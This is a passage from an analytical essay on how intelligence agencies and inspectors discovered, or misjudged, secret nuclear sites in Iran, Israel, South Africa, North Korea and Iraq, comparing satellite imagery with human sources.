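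When a reporter asked why they had not spoken up sooner, an official replied that at an early stage of construction "a facility like this could have multiple uses." In *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (Global Issues, 2009), Porter took this to mean that the United States had known only of a possible nuclear site and not of its function. He omits the official's later statement in the same briefing that "from the very beginning" there had been information that Iran intended a secret centrifuge plant, and that the governments were waiting for the construction to catch up with that intention. The official may, however, have overstated the quality of the early intelligence.

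The U.S. State Department's *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009), a cable sent to American embassies that day, contains details that no satellite could have supplied. It says that within Iran's atomic energy organization, only the most senior people knew of the site. It gives the planned number of centrifuges but says that Washington did not know their type. It also says that earlier in 2009 Iran had been installing the infrastructure for centrifuges, work that would have taken place inside the mountain. Someone with access must have disclosed this information, written it in a document that others obtained, or discussed it on a monitored line.

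The exile group that had announced Natanz seems to have played no part this time. An Iranian exile group was publicizing other alleged weapons sites that week, and the cable instructed diplomats to say that none of them was believed to be the plant near Qom.

### The British spy

The person with access may have been Alireza Akbari, whom Iran later executed. (He is not Ali Reza Askari, the former deputy minister who reportedly spoke about Syria's program.) *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts* (2023), a *New York Times* investigation carried by the *Irish Times*, cites three Western intelligence and national security officials who said that Akbari had given Britain intelligence on Fordow and that a British official passed it to Israel and other friendly services in 2008. The *New York Times* had reported in 2019 that the source on Fordow was a British spy, but did not name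 the person. Britain has never acknowledged that Akbari worked for it.

If this is right, the dates suggest that the Americans first picked out the mountain from imagery and a human source then identified the plant. The Americans were looking for a second plant and watching many tunnels, and in 2006 the battery made one of them stand out. Their formal estimate at the end of 2007 still included no second enrichment site. In 2008 the British shared what their spy had told them, and in 2009 further evidence of the work inside gave the Americans high confidence.

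This account is a reconstruction, and the statement that Washington had information about Iran's intention from the very beginning does not fit it well. If that is true and the beginning was 2006, there was an inside source before the British briefing of 2008. Akbari may have told the British much earlier than they told anyone else, or there may have been another source who has never been publicly named.

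The governments have kept secret most of the information that would settle this. At the briefing, officials refused to say which of the three countries had made the discovery, in what year, or when construction started. Panetta spoke only of "multiple sources," and nobody has published the evidence that raised confidence in 2009.

### Why Iran wrote to the IAEA

According to the State Department cable, Iran's short letter of 21 September announced a pilot enrichment plant, said that the "required infrastructure has been established," and promised more information "in an appropriate and due time."

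The American officials in Pittsburgh presented Iran's letter as a response to being caught. They said Iran had learned "fairly recently" that the secrecy of the site was compromised. The officials said they had known this before the letter arrived and had expected Iran to come forward, but they would not say how Iran had found out. Yet "We do not know" was the entire prepared answer issued that day to the question of why Iran had decided to reveal the plant now.

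Porter concluded that American intelligence did not know Iran's reasons and that the official's story was unfounded. The official's account and the "We do not know" answer can both be true, because the United States could know that Iran had discovered the surveillance without knowing that this was why Iran wrote. The official declined to speculate about Iranian motives when a reporter pressed him. But the heading above the "We do not know" answer shows that the intelligence agencies drafted it. The White House, which wanted other governments to support sanctions, had made the connection sound much more certain than the agencies would.

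Porter argues instead that Iran kept Fordow secret because it feared being bombed, and disclosed it when the fear eased. In early 2007 the Bush administration sent a second carrier group to the Persian Gulf and held a large naval exercise there. Iran withdrew from the stricter reporting rule two days after the exercise began. An Iranian politician said at the time that Iran should not volunteer information about its nuclear sites because the Americans might misuse it. This plausibly explains the 2007 decision, but for September 2009 Porter offers only the inference that Iran felt less threatened.

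A third explanation is that the letter was meant to blunt criticism before Iran met six world powers in Geneva, as scheduled, on 1 October. *Iran's secret nuclear plant and the US, UK and French response*, a briefing from BICOM, a British pro-Israel research center, reports this view.

Iran said that it was volunteering information early. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., allies to press Iran for free access to facility*, Salehi was "shocked" by the reaction and said that Iran had no duty to disclose the plant for another year. If he was right, the rule does not explain why Iran, after years of secrecy, disclosed the plant when it did, in a letter that omitted even its location. Iran most likely acted because it knew the site had been discovered, and a government that expected to be exposed would also want to give its own account before the Geneva talks. But the public evidence that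 Iran knew comes entirely from American officials who would not explain how they learned this.

### What the inspectors saw

IAEA inspectors visited Fordow in late October 2009 and confirmed that it was an enrichment plant. Construction was at an advanced stage, but no centrifuges had been installed. The remaining dispute was over what kind of uranium the plant was meant to produce.

*The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, by Albright, Pabian and Stricker, describes what inspectors noticed in the plant's two centrifuge halls. The pipes in one hall were consistent with Iran's claim that it would make uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. In the other, Iranian workers were tearing out all the pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the centrifuges. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium. When the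 inspectors came back two weeks later, every pipe in that hall was gone.

The size of the feed area mattered because highly enriched uranium can start an accidental chain reaction if too much is kept together, so operators store it in small containers, while a hall that takes in natural uranium needs large ones. Some inspectors concluded that the second hall had been designed to raise uranium from 20 percent enrichment to 90, and that Iran was hastily converting it. Albright and colleagues find this convincing but admit that not everyone does and that some of the evidence contradicts it. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, Iran explained the pipework differently, saying it had changed the number of centrifuges in each group to fit a tunnel not designed for enrichment.

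Outside analysts disagreed about whether the plant made sense for weapons. American officials calculated that 3,000 centrifuges could produce about one bomb's worth of uranium a year and were far too few to supply a power reactor. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* argued that the plant on its own suited neither weapons nor power, and that Iran must be planning to expand it or to build more like it. ISIS thought the plant could make up to twice as much weapons-grade uranium as the federation had calculated. Imagery could not settle the question, because the answer depended on the centrifuges and on what Iran meant to feed into them.

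### The archive from Tehran

In early 2018 Israel seized a large collection of Iranian nuclear records in Tehran. The records included a photograph of a construction site labelled as part of the Al Ghadir project. Albright and colleagues matched the buildings in it to the support buildings at Fordow and dated the picture to 2004 or earlier. When they laid tunnel diagrams from the archive over a satellite image of the mountain, the entrances lined up.

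According to the documents, Al Ghadir belonged to the Amad Plan, Iran's program in the early 2000s to build five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. Construction began as early as 2002. The plant was meant to enrich uranium from 3 percent to above 90 percent, making enough for at least one or two weapons a year. A draft agreement transferred this last stage of enrichment from the atomic energy organization to the defense ministry.

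Albright and colleagues estimate that a small plant can produce roughly three times as much weapons-grade uranium in a year if it starts with uranium enriched to 3 percent instead of natural uranium. Natural uranium has about 993 other atoms for every 7 of uranium-235, while 3 percent uranium has about 226, so more than three quarters of the unwanted atoms are already gone. The higher output weakens the argument that Fordow was too small to be for weapons, provided that Iran had another plant to supply the 3 percent uranium.

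The archive also led Brannan's institute to reinterpret the pictures from 2004. Brannan had judged that the two covered entrances probably had nothing to do with enrichment, though in 2009 he had asked for Iranian documents on this point. The institute now concluded that the entrances had been part of an enrichment plant all along, and that Iran's story of a converted military shelter was false.

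As far as Albright and colleagues can determine, neither Western intelligence nor the IAEA knew of the Al Ghadir project or its role before 2018. If so, the plant went unidentified for at least four years after digging began, and its original purpose stayed unknown for about sixteen. The high confidence of 2009 covered what the building was, but not who had first ordered it or why.

The government that stole these papers had long argued that Iran wanted a bomb. The photograph, the diagrams and the mountain match, which is good evidence that the records concern Fordow. The claim that the plant was meant for weapons-grade uranium rests instead on the written documents and on what the inspectors saw in 2009. The archive has nothing on what happened to the plant after Iran reorganized the program in 2003, when the military handed it to the atomic energy organization. Iran maintains that it designed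 Fordow only for low-enriched uranium.

### After the strikes of June 2025

By 2025 Fordow's location and purpose were public knowledge, but seeing inside was again difficult. In June 2025 American aircraft dropped very large penetrating bombs on the mountain, above halls thought to lie 80 to 90 metres down. Satellite pictures showed craters, one over the suspected position of a ventilation shaft and another over a corner of what analysts believed was the centrifuge hall.

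The BBC's *Damaged or destroyed* explains how little could be concluded from this. The pictures showed no great subsidence, which suggested that the bombs had not broken through to the main hall. But centrifuges spin so fast that shock alone had probably wrecked many of them, which a satellite could not confirm either. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, labeled "low confidence," estimated that the attack had set the whole program back by months rather than years. The BBC says a better assessment would need other sources, including seismic readings, intercepted conversations and informers. Pictures taken shortly before the attack also showed a line of trucks at Fordow, but not what they took away.

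The IAEA (2025) reported that it had stopped all its work on the ground in Iran when the attacks began, and followed the damage through commercial satellite pictures. In February 2026 it could see activity at Fordow but could not establish its purpose without access, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. A new war began at the end of that month, and nuclear facilities were among the targets again. By July, Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reported little movement at Fordow in new satellite pictures. This is consistent with an abandoned site, but it doesn't show what is left in the halls.

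In June 2026 Grossi, the IAEA's head, indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under an interim deal between Iran and the United States (ABC News, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites*, 2026). By mid-November they had not been to any of the sites bombed in 2025. Grossi told the IAEA's Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, including about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent that had been spread among Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan before the war.

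The inspectors have also lost track of a plant that Iran did declare. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, the day the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

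## Sites that were seen first from above

At Fordow, imagery seems to have come before the spy. It may also have come first in four other cases: Israel's reactor at Dimona, a South African test site in the Kalahari Desert, North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, and the tunnels Iran is digging at Pickaxe Mountain, beside Natanz. These are the best counterexamples to the rule that imagery mostly confirms what insiders first reveal, though only Yongbyon is a clear one. (Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and South Africa had not yet joined in 1977, so neither had promised to declare all its nuclear sites to the IAEA.)

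### Dimona from the air

In October 1957 France secretly agreed to supply Israel with a large reactor that could make plutonium. Work began early in 1958 near Dimona, a town in the Negev Desert. Because of the upheavals in Lebanon and Iraq, the CIA was often flying over the Middle East at the time with the U-2, a spy plane that cruised above 65,000 feet. Its photo analysts were already monitoring an Israeli bombing range in the Negev.

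In *The Samson Option* (Hersh, 1991), two of those analysts, Dino Brugioni and his chief Arthur Lundahl, recall first seeing a fence around a large, barren area, which they took for a place to test ammunition. Then they saw a new road from Beersheba, 40 kilometres to the north, followed by workers and heavy machinery. The crews dug deep and poured far more reinforced concrete than an ammunition range would need. "Whenever you build something nuclear you build it thick and deep," Brugioni said. When the footings of a round dome appeared, Lundahl took the pictures to President Eisenhower.

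The analysts measured the heaps of soil to estimate the size of the excavations, until the Israelis began removing the soil in covered trucks. They also compared Dimona's layout with that of Marcoule, the French plutonium center, which American embassy staff photographed with hidden cameras from planes. The likeness suggested that a second pit at Dimona was for a reprocessing plant. According to Hersh, by the end of 1959 neither analyst doubted that Israel wanted a bomb.

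No declassified document confirms this account. Lundahl briefed without notes because Eisenhower did not want any. Hersh places the White House briefing in late 1958 or early 1959, but calls his dates approximations. Lundahl remembered informing Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who left that post in 1958, so the pictures may have circulated earlier than Hersh thought, or Lundahl may have misremembered. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, call Hersh's account persuasive but say it needs support from government records. The records they have collected do not establish how revealing the U-2 pictures were or who saw them.

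If the two analysts remembered correctly, the pictures led to no official conclusion mainly because so few people saw them. Access was often limited to the president and his closest aides, and only a handful of officials at the Atomic Energy Commission had clearance. Lundahl expected the White House to order more flights and a fuller analysis, as it usually did, but "nobody came back to me, ever, on Israel." Brugioni said that people with careers to protect were careful about passing on anything about Israel. He never worked out whether the White House wanted Israel to have the bomb. John Hadden, who ran the CIA's Tel Aviv station from 1964, believed that officials sympathetic to Israel had deliberately held information back.

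### What people on the ground added

American agencies reviewed the failure in January 1961 and blamed poor handling of the information they had. Their review does not mention U-2 pictures, according to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, although its fairly low classification may explain the omission. The agencies found that useful reports had been arriving since April 1958, when the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, Ernst David Bergmann, told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor. Analysts assumed he meant a small research reactor that the United States was supplying. In June 1959 Norway told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, but the memorandum about the sale never got past the middle levels of the State Department. At about the same time, a report on the Negev site came from "special intelligence sources,"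 a phrase that usually meant intercepted communications. Analysts discounted it because another claim in the report was plainly false.

The earliest declassified American document that mentions Dimona is an embassy report of 2 August 1960, based on third-hand information. The director of an Israeli oil company had told an employee of an American engineering firm that Frenchmen were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. The employee told the embassy, adding that he understood the work had been going on for about two years. The report took weeks to reach nuclear specialists in Washington, and the State Department sent their questions to its embassies in October as a routine request.

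*Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor is Kept No Secret* (JTA, 1960) reported that buses full of workers left Beersheba for the site each morning and that anyone could see it from the road. When the American ambassador asked about it during a helicopter flight that September, an Israeli official improvised and said it was a textile plant. Ian Smart, a young British diplomat, noticed French-registered Renaults parked in Beersheba and reported his suspicion that Israel was building a reactor. He later asked Hersh how anyone could have got beyond suspicion "without putting a U-2 over it." If Brugioni was right, the Americans had already been flying U-2s over the site for more than two years.

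In late 1960, American and British military attachés photographed the reactor's dome from the ground. The CIA gave its attachés cameras with preset lenses and offered to pay for the wine if they needed a picnic as an excuse.

The most valuable witness was Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan who was advising Israel on training. His hosts described the site as an agricultural research station, but Gomberg noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared projects needed. Someone at the Weizmann Institute also let slip that one laboratory expected to handle grams of plutonium. On 1 December, Gomberg told American officials that Israel was secretly building a large reactor.

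A week later, on 8 December, a formal intelligence estimate concluded that Israel was building a reactor complex and that making plutonium for weapons was at least one of its main purposes. CIA director Allen Dulles passed around the attaché's photographs at that day's National Security Council meeting. Newspapers had reported the story by mid-December, and on 21 December Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that the reactor was for peaceful purposes.

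### Four possible reactors

Even then, American specialists could not agree on what kind of reactor it was. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site Near Beersheba* (1960), dated 9 December, lists four possibilities. It describes two construction areas about 1,500 feet apart, one with the unfinished dome and the other, further along, with a tall cylinder. If the cylinder was an exhaust stack, it probably belonged to an air-cooled reactor that could be running by mid-1961. If it was a water tank, the main reactor was probably the one under the dome and would start later.

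| Possible reactor | Heat output (megawatts) | Earliest start | Plutonium a year (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, air-cooled | 100 | Mid-1961 | 30 |
| Heavy water, for power and plutonium | 100 | Mid-1962 | 30 |
| Graphite, gas-cooled, for power and plutonium | 200–300 | 1963 | 60–90 |
| Heavy water, for research | 15 | Mid-1962 | 4 |

If a first weapon takes eight kilograms of plutonium, the IAEA's figure, this range runs from one bomb every two years to eleven a year. The power lines looked too large for a research reactor alone, and the commission thought the larger heavy-water reactor was most likely. It was right about the heavy water. A 1957 Norwegian letter cited by Cohen and Burr refers to a heavy-water "production reactor" of 40 megawatts, less than half the power the commission guessed. Gomberg also noticed the likeness to Marcoule when officials showed him photographs. The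 likeness correctly suggested that the reactor was for plutonium, but the Marcoule reactor he had in mind used graphite.

Reprocessing was harder to establish because Israel was building the plant for it underground. According to Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, only one American report, from December 1960, stated outright that the complex would include a reprocessing plant, and later American assessments treated the question as open until the late 1960s. American attachés collected grass near the fence to test for plutonium, and the Israelis planted trees to block the view.

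Dimona therefore contradicts the rule only if Brugioni and Lundahl are right about 1958. I am inclined to accept their basic story, since the building was enormous and the U-2 was flying over the region, but the certainty they recall having by 1959 may partly be hindsight. If we count only the documents, the oil executive's gossip identified the site as a reactor before any picture did.

### The Kalahari test site, 1977

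In early August 1977, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter that South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear weapon in the Kalahari Desert. He sent a similar letter to the British prime minister on 8 August. A Soviet satellite had found the site a week earlier, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*, which draws on released British papers. South Africa had drilled two shafts 750 feet deep for underground explosions at Vastrap, near the border with Botswana.

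The Soviet message apparently took the Americans by surprise. In *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, Christopher (1977) sent the White House a draft reply dated 10 August. In it, Washington says it has "no evidence" of a planned test and asks the Soviets for the site's coordinates, size and layout. Four days later, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the French foreign minister that American technical intelligence had confirmed a facility that had many of the essential features of an underground test site. His message, the State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), still proposes an inspection to establish "conclusively" what the site was for.

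The British papers suggest that the United States already had similar satellite pictures before Brezhnev wrote. That need not contradict the draft reply. The pictures may have gone unexamined because nobody had a reason to study that part of the desert, or analysts may have seen the site without recognizing it. Either way, a letter from a rival government alerted Washington to the site, and imagery then confirmed it.

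The available evidence favors imagery as the Soviets' own cue too, but this is less certain. Brezhnev did not name his sources. An American intelligence official thought the Soviets had improved their satellite photography with new high-resolution cameras from the Zeiss works in East Germany, according to NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a news agency report from that month. But Moscow also had a spy in the South African navy, Dieter Gerhardt, whom the Americans caught in 1983, and he could have told the Soviets where to look. Some earlier warning is plausible, because one week is a short time to find two boreholes in a desert, work out their purpose and write to heads of government. Neither Christopher's draft nor the released parts of Vance's message mention a spy, but the Americans are unlikely to have known of one in 1977.

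The site was easy to interpret because an underground test requires deep shafts far from any town, and little else in that desert could explain them. American pictures also showed a testing tower and other structures, a combination that drilling for water or minerals would not need. The pictures could not show whether South Africa had a bomb to put in the shaft. That depended on an enrichment plant elsewhere.

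The news became public almost at once. In his draft, Christopher complained that Moscow had raised the matter while releasing a press statement, and by 22 August the Soviet news agency was accusing Western countries of helping South Africa build a bomb. South Africa insisted that its program was peaceful. Full confirmation came only in 1993, when its government admitted that it had built nuclear weapons.

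### Yongbyon

North Korea's plutonium reactor is the clearest case of discovery from above. American analysts already had reason to watch Yongbyon, 85 kilometres north of Pyongyang, because the Soviet Union had helped build a research reactor there. Declassified satellite pictures show that construction at Yongbyon began between June 1963 and July 1964, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. A picture from April 1972 shows barracks, laboratories and new perimeter roads. CSIS's *Yongbyon Declassified Part VII* describes a much larger expansion that began in the early 1980s.

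That expansion included the plutonium reactor. American satellites photographed it under construction from about 1982 and had recorded its stack and cooling tower by 1984. Like the later reactor at Al Kibar, it resembles Calder Hall in Britain. It produces about 25 megawatts of heat, enough to make plutonium for roughly one weapon a year if the National Academies' figures scale down proportionally.

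The cooling tower was the most revealing feature, since few buildings other than a reactor would need one in a remote valley. North Korea also built in the open over several years, so satellites could photograph the reactor's parts before walls and roofs covered them. Syria later built its reactor at Al Kibar without a cooling tower and kept the reactor's parts covered during construction.

The cue therefore came in about 1982 and the identification by about 1984. The public learned of the reactor from press reports in the late 1980s. Inspectors confirmed it in May 1992, when the IAEA photographed the cooling tower and the top of the reactor core. *Yongbyong Nuclear Site Ground Imagery* (Institute for Science and International Security, 1992) includes those pictures and also shows a much larger reactor then under construction.

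Overhead imagery again gave the first evidence in 2010, when North Korea started building a light-water reactor in late September, according to *North Korea from 30000 feet*. The site was near the cooling tower that North Korea had blown up in June 2008 as a gesture in disarmament talks. At an early stage, the reactor's concrete containment was only about a metre high, out of a planned 40. However, a centrifuge hall in the same complex had gone unnoticed.

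North Korea now seems to be trying to hide the older reactor's heat. Since it finished renovating the outside of the building in summer 2025, infrared satellites have detected no warmth from the walls or roof, and some readings are colder than the nearby river. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* suggests insulating cladding is the likely cause. But the reactor still has to release its heat, and the cooling water flowing into the river shows that it is running.

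### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran itself was the first to disclose publicly the large tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, two kilometres south of Natanz. In 2020, after suspected Israeli sabotage wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, Ali Akbar Salehi announced that Iran had broken ground on an underground replacement nearby. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* recounts that the IAEA has since asked for information and access, and that Iran has reportedly never answered. No published evidence shows that a foreign government knew of the plan before Salehi spoke. His announcement prompted outsiders to look for the site, and they then followed the work in satellite pictures.

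A smaller complex in the same mountains is a better counterexample. *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* (Albright and Burkhard, 2025) dates it to 2007. Iran has never explained it. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, it seemed dormant for more than a decade before activity slowly resumed in about 2020. The institute suspects that Iran may have moved enriched uranium there from Natanz during the June 2025 war, partly because crews have since hardened and buried the entrances. This suspicion is a reason to inspect the tunnels but does not establish what is in them.

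Outsiders know the most about the larger complex's size. Its entrances are 6 metres wide and 8 metres tall, so each metre of tunnel of that size would produce up to 48 cubic metres of rock, and more once the rock is broken up. Crews dumped the rock in large mounds outside. Experts at the James Martin Center used the mounds and other satellite data to estimate that the halls lie 80 to 100 metres down, according to an Associated Press report in UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain*. That is at least as deep as the estimates for Fordow. By September 2025 Iran had also finished the main wall of a security perimeter around the whole range.

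None of this establishes what the halls are for. The Week's *Iran could be building a secret uranium enrichment centre* (2025) reports three possibilities that CSIS analysts considered: Iran could be finishing the assembly hall it announced, moving in work from its damaged plants at Isfahan, such as making the uranium gas that centrifuges use, or building a secret enrichment plant. All three could use the same tunnels and entrances. When asked about the construction in September 2025, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said satellite imagery was not enough to determine what was happening there. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but CSIS also says that imagery alone cannot easily settle the site's full purpose.

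Construction increased sharply in 2026, during a war in which the mountain was again not attacked. Israeli intelligence says that Iran has moved centrifuges into it (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says*), and Ynet puts the reported number in the thousands. If this is true, the information probably came from a person or an intercept, not from imagery. But Israel has an interest in the answer, and President Trump was threatening to bomb the site. Centrifuges inside the mountain would not prove that Iran was enriching uranium there, because a centrifuge assembly hall would contain them too.

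By mid-November 2026 inspectors had not confirmed any of these claims. The larger complex may not even count as an undeclared site. An assembly hall would handle no nuclear material, and Iran no longer applies the protocol that would require it to report such work. But under the IAEA's reading of Iran's obligations, a secret enrichment plant would count as undeclared.

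## False alarms and missed sites in North Korea, Iraq and South Africa

Nobody outside Iran has shown whether Pickaxe Mountain is a secret enrichment plant or a false alarm, and earlier assessments of other countries produced both false alarms and missed sites. The United States suspected an underground reactor at Kumchang-ri in North Korea but found empty tunnels. It invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over a nuclear program that had ended twelve years before. But North Korea also equipped a centrifuge hall at a complex that satellites regularly photographed, and South Africa made nuclear weapons through the 1980s in a plant that outsiders apparently never identified.

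### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 American newspapers reported that US officials suspected a secret nuclear site inside a mountain near Kumchang-ri, north-west of Yongbyon. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program and build no more reactors of the Yongbyon type, so a hidden reactor would have been a serious breach.

The public case rested largely on things a satellite could see. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the amount of excavated soil led some analysts to think the site could hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant. They took dams and a pipeline for parts of a cooling system. South Korean reports put the excavation at 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a 200-megawatt reactor, and mentioned a large military guard (FAS's *Kumchangni*). That October Kim Deog-ryong, an opposition member of South Korea's parliament, predicted that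 nuclear plants in the area would start up in 2002 or 2003 and soon supply eight to ten weapons a year. He cited a dam, electric wiring and the presence of elite engineers as proof. No satellite could have identified the engineers, so he must also have had an informant or heard a rumor.

The size of a rock heap shows roughly how much crews removed, but not the shape of the space they left. A volume of 400,000 cubic metres could be a single hall 100 metres square and 40 metres high, which might suit a reactor, or more than 8 kilometres of tunnel as wide and tall as the entrances at Pickaxe Mountain. Dams and power lines would serve an arms factory or a hydroelectric station as well as they would a reactor.

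Kenneth Quinones, who had worked on North Korea at the State Department, was among those who doubted the story at the time. He argued that intelligence officials were leaking it to influence policy. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he drew on his own travels to point out that the country put many kinds of facilities underground, and he urged an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

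Arranging an inspection of the tunnels took months. North Korean officials first said that the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. The two governments agreed on terms in March 1999, after four rounds of talks, according to the Arms Control Association. North Korea dropped its demand for cash. The United States offered a pilot project for growing potatoes and kept sending food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. According to NTI, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food aid after the inspection, worth about $300 million.

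A team of 14 Americans spent three days at the site in May. They measured every underground area of the main complex and criss-crossed the tunnels following their own plan, according to the State Department report in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

The tunnels' emptiness alone proved little, because North Korea had had nine months' warning and a State Department spokesman said that construction had not reached the stage at which equipment would be expected (Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea*, 1999). The measurements were better evidence, because a government can truck machines away, as Iraq did with its calutron magnets, but cannot easily make a reactor hall smaller. The Americans concluded that the tunnels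 were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor and poorly suited to reprocessing, though North Korea could adapt them with substantial changes. A second team found the tunnels still empty a year later (U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*, 2000).

Analysts had therefore read too much into an ambiguous picture, and it took a visit to the site to correct them, about nine months after the story broke. The visitors did not establish what the tunnels were for. North Korean officials had called the tunnels a food store and also said they served national security.

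### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for four years. In their absence, exiles supplied much of the public case that Saddam Hussein was trying to build a bomb again. In December 2001 the New York Times reported that a civil engineer, Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, said he had helped renovate secret sites for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in private villas, in underground wells and beneath a Baghdad hospital. An exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown had arranged the interview. The journalist James Bamford later reported that the CIA had given al-Haideri a lie-detector test that same month and concluded that he was making it up. American officials took him back to Iraq in early 2004, and he reportedly could not point out any weapons sites.

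Khidhir Hamza, the Iraqi scientist who had spoken about magnet software from CERN, was a more plausible witness because he had worked on the bomb. In July 2002 he told a Senate committee that Iraq could have enough material for three weapons by 2005. But he had left Iraq in 1994, and he credited the estimate to German intelligence. He also said that Iraq had about a ton of slightly enriched uranium, which was roughly true. Iraq had bought 1,767 kilograms of uranium dioxide enriched to 2.6 percent, which contained about 40 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA had this material under safeguards. Iraq would have needed a working enrichment plant to turn it into bomb material, and Hamza had no first-hand knowledge of one.

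(The most notorious Iraqi informant, an engineer in Germany code-named "Curveball," spoke about mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and he later admitted that he had invented them.)

Satellite pictures seemed to support the exiles. In October 2002 President Bush said that photographs showed Iraq rebuilding at its former nuclear sites. The White House published pictures of one of them, Al Furat, where Iraq had planned to make and run centrifuges before the 1991 war. The construction was real, but a new roof at Al Furat looked suspicious only because of Iraq's earlier plans for the building. The pictures and the exiles' claims seemed to confirm each other, but both were convincing mostly because of Iraq's old nuclear program, and neither showed that it had a new one.

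The intelligence agencies themselves relied more on evidence about purchases. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, and in an estimate that October most agencies took them for centrifuge parts. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002 and used the satellite pictures as a list of places to visit. On 27 January 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had been to every building that imagery showed as new or altered in the previous four years, and had found no banned nuclear work. By 7 March they had made 218 inspections at 141 sites, and he reported no plausible sign that the program had revived. He also said that the evidence suggested the tubes were for rockets, and that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

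That conclusion was right, and the inspectors reached it in little more than three months. It did not change American policy, and the invasion began on 20 March 2003. Vice President Dick Cheney had said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and argued that the IAEA had underestimated Iraq before. The agency had done so in the 1980s, when inspectors saw only what Iraq had declared, but in 2003 they had been inside the buildings in the photographs.

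The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), an American-led team that David Kay headed at first, then searched the country and questioned its scientists. It published its final report in autumn 2004. The report's volume *Nuclear* concludes that Saddam ended the program in 1991 and that there was no concerted effort to restart it afterward. Jafar, who had run the calutron work, told the group that Iraq had had only two contacts with Niger after 1998: an ambassador had invited Niger's president to Baghdad, and a minister from Niger had come to ask for oil. Investigators found an unsigned oil contract that fits the second story, and a 2001 letter in which Iraq's embassy in Nairobi turned down uranium offered by a Ugandan businessman. However, a British inquiry in 2004 judged its own government's claim about African uranium to be well founded, so whether Iraq sought uranium in Africa remains in dispute.

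The ISG also found things that would have looked suspicious from outside. Iraq had raised its nuclear scientists' pay and stopped them from leaving. It was acquiring a magnet production line and carbon-fiber winding machines, both of which could have helped a centrifuge program, but the ISG found no sign that they were intended for one. Two scientists had kept papers and equipment from the old enrichment work. One, the former head of the centrifuge program, had buried his in his garden, where neither satellites nor inspectors had found them.

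Much of this account comes from Iraqi officials who had reason to play down what they had done, and looters had damaged many of the factories before the ISG could study them. But the IAEA had reached the same conclusion before the looting, by a different method. The false alarm lasted about five months from the October estimate if the IAEA's report counts as the correction, and about two years if only the ISG's does.

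### The centrifuge hall at Yongbyon

On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials at Yongbyon took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to a window overlooking a hall of centrifuges. He had expected a couple of dozen, according to Crail's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. The hall held more than a thousand, and his hosts said there were 2,000. Hecker (2010) estimates in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that the plant could make up to two tonnes of reactor-grade uranium a year or, if the operators connected the machines differently, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for one or two weapons.

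Hecker had visited the same building in February 2008 to check that North Korea had disabled the workshop for reactor fuel rods it then housed. American officials continued to monitor the building until North Korea expelled them in April 2009. His hosts said work on the centrifuge plant began that same month.

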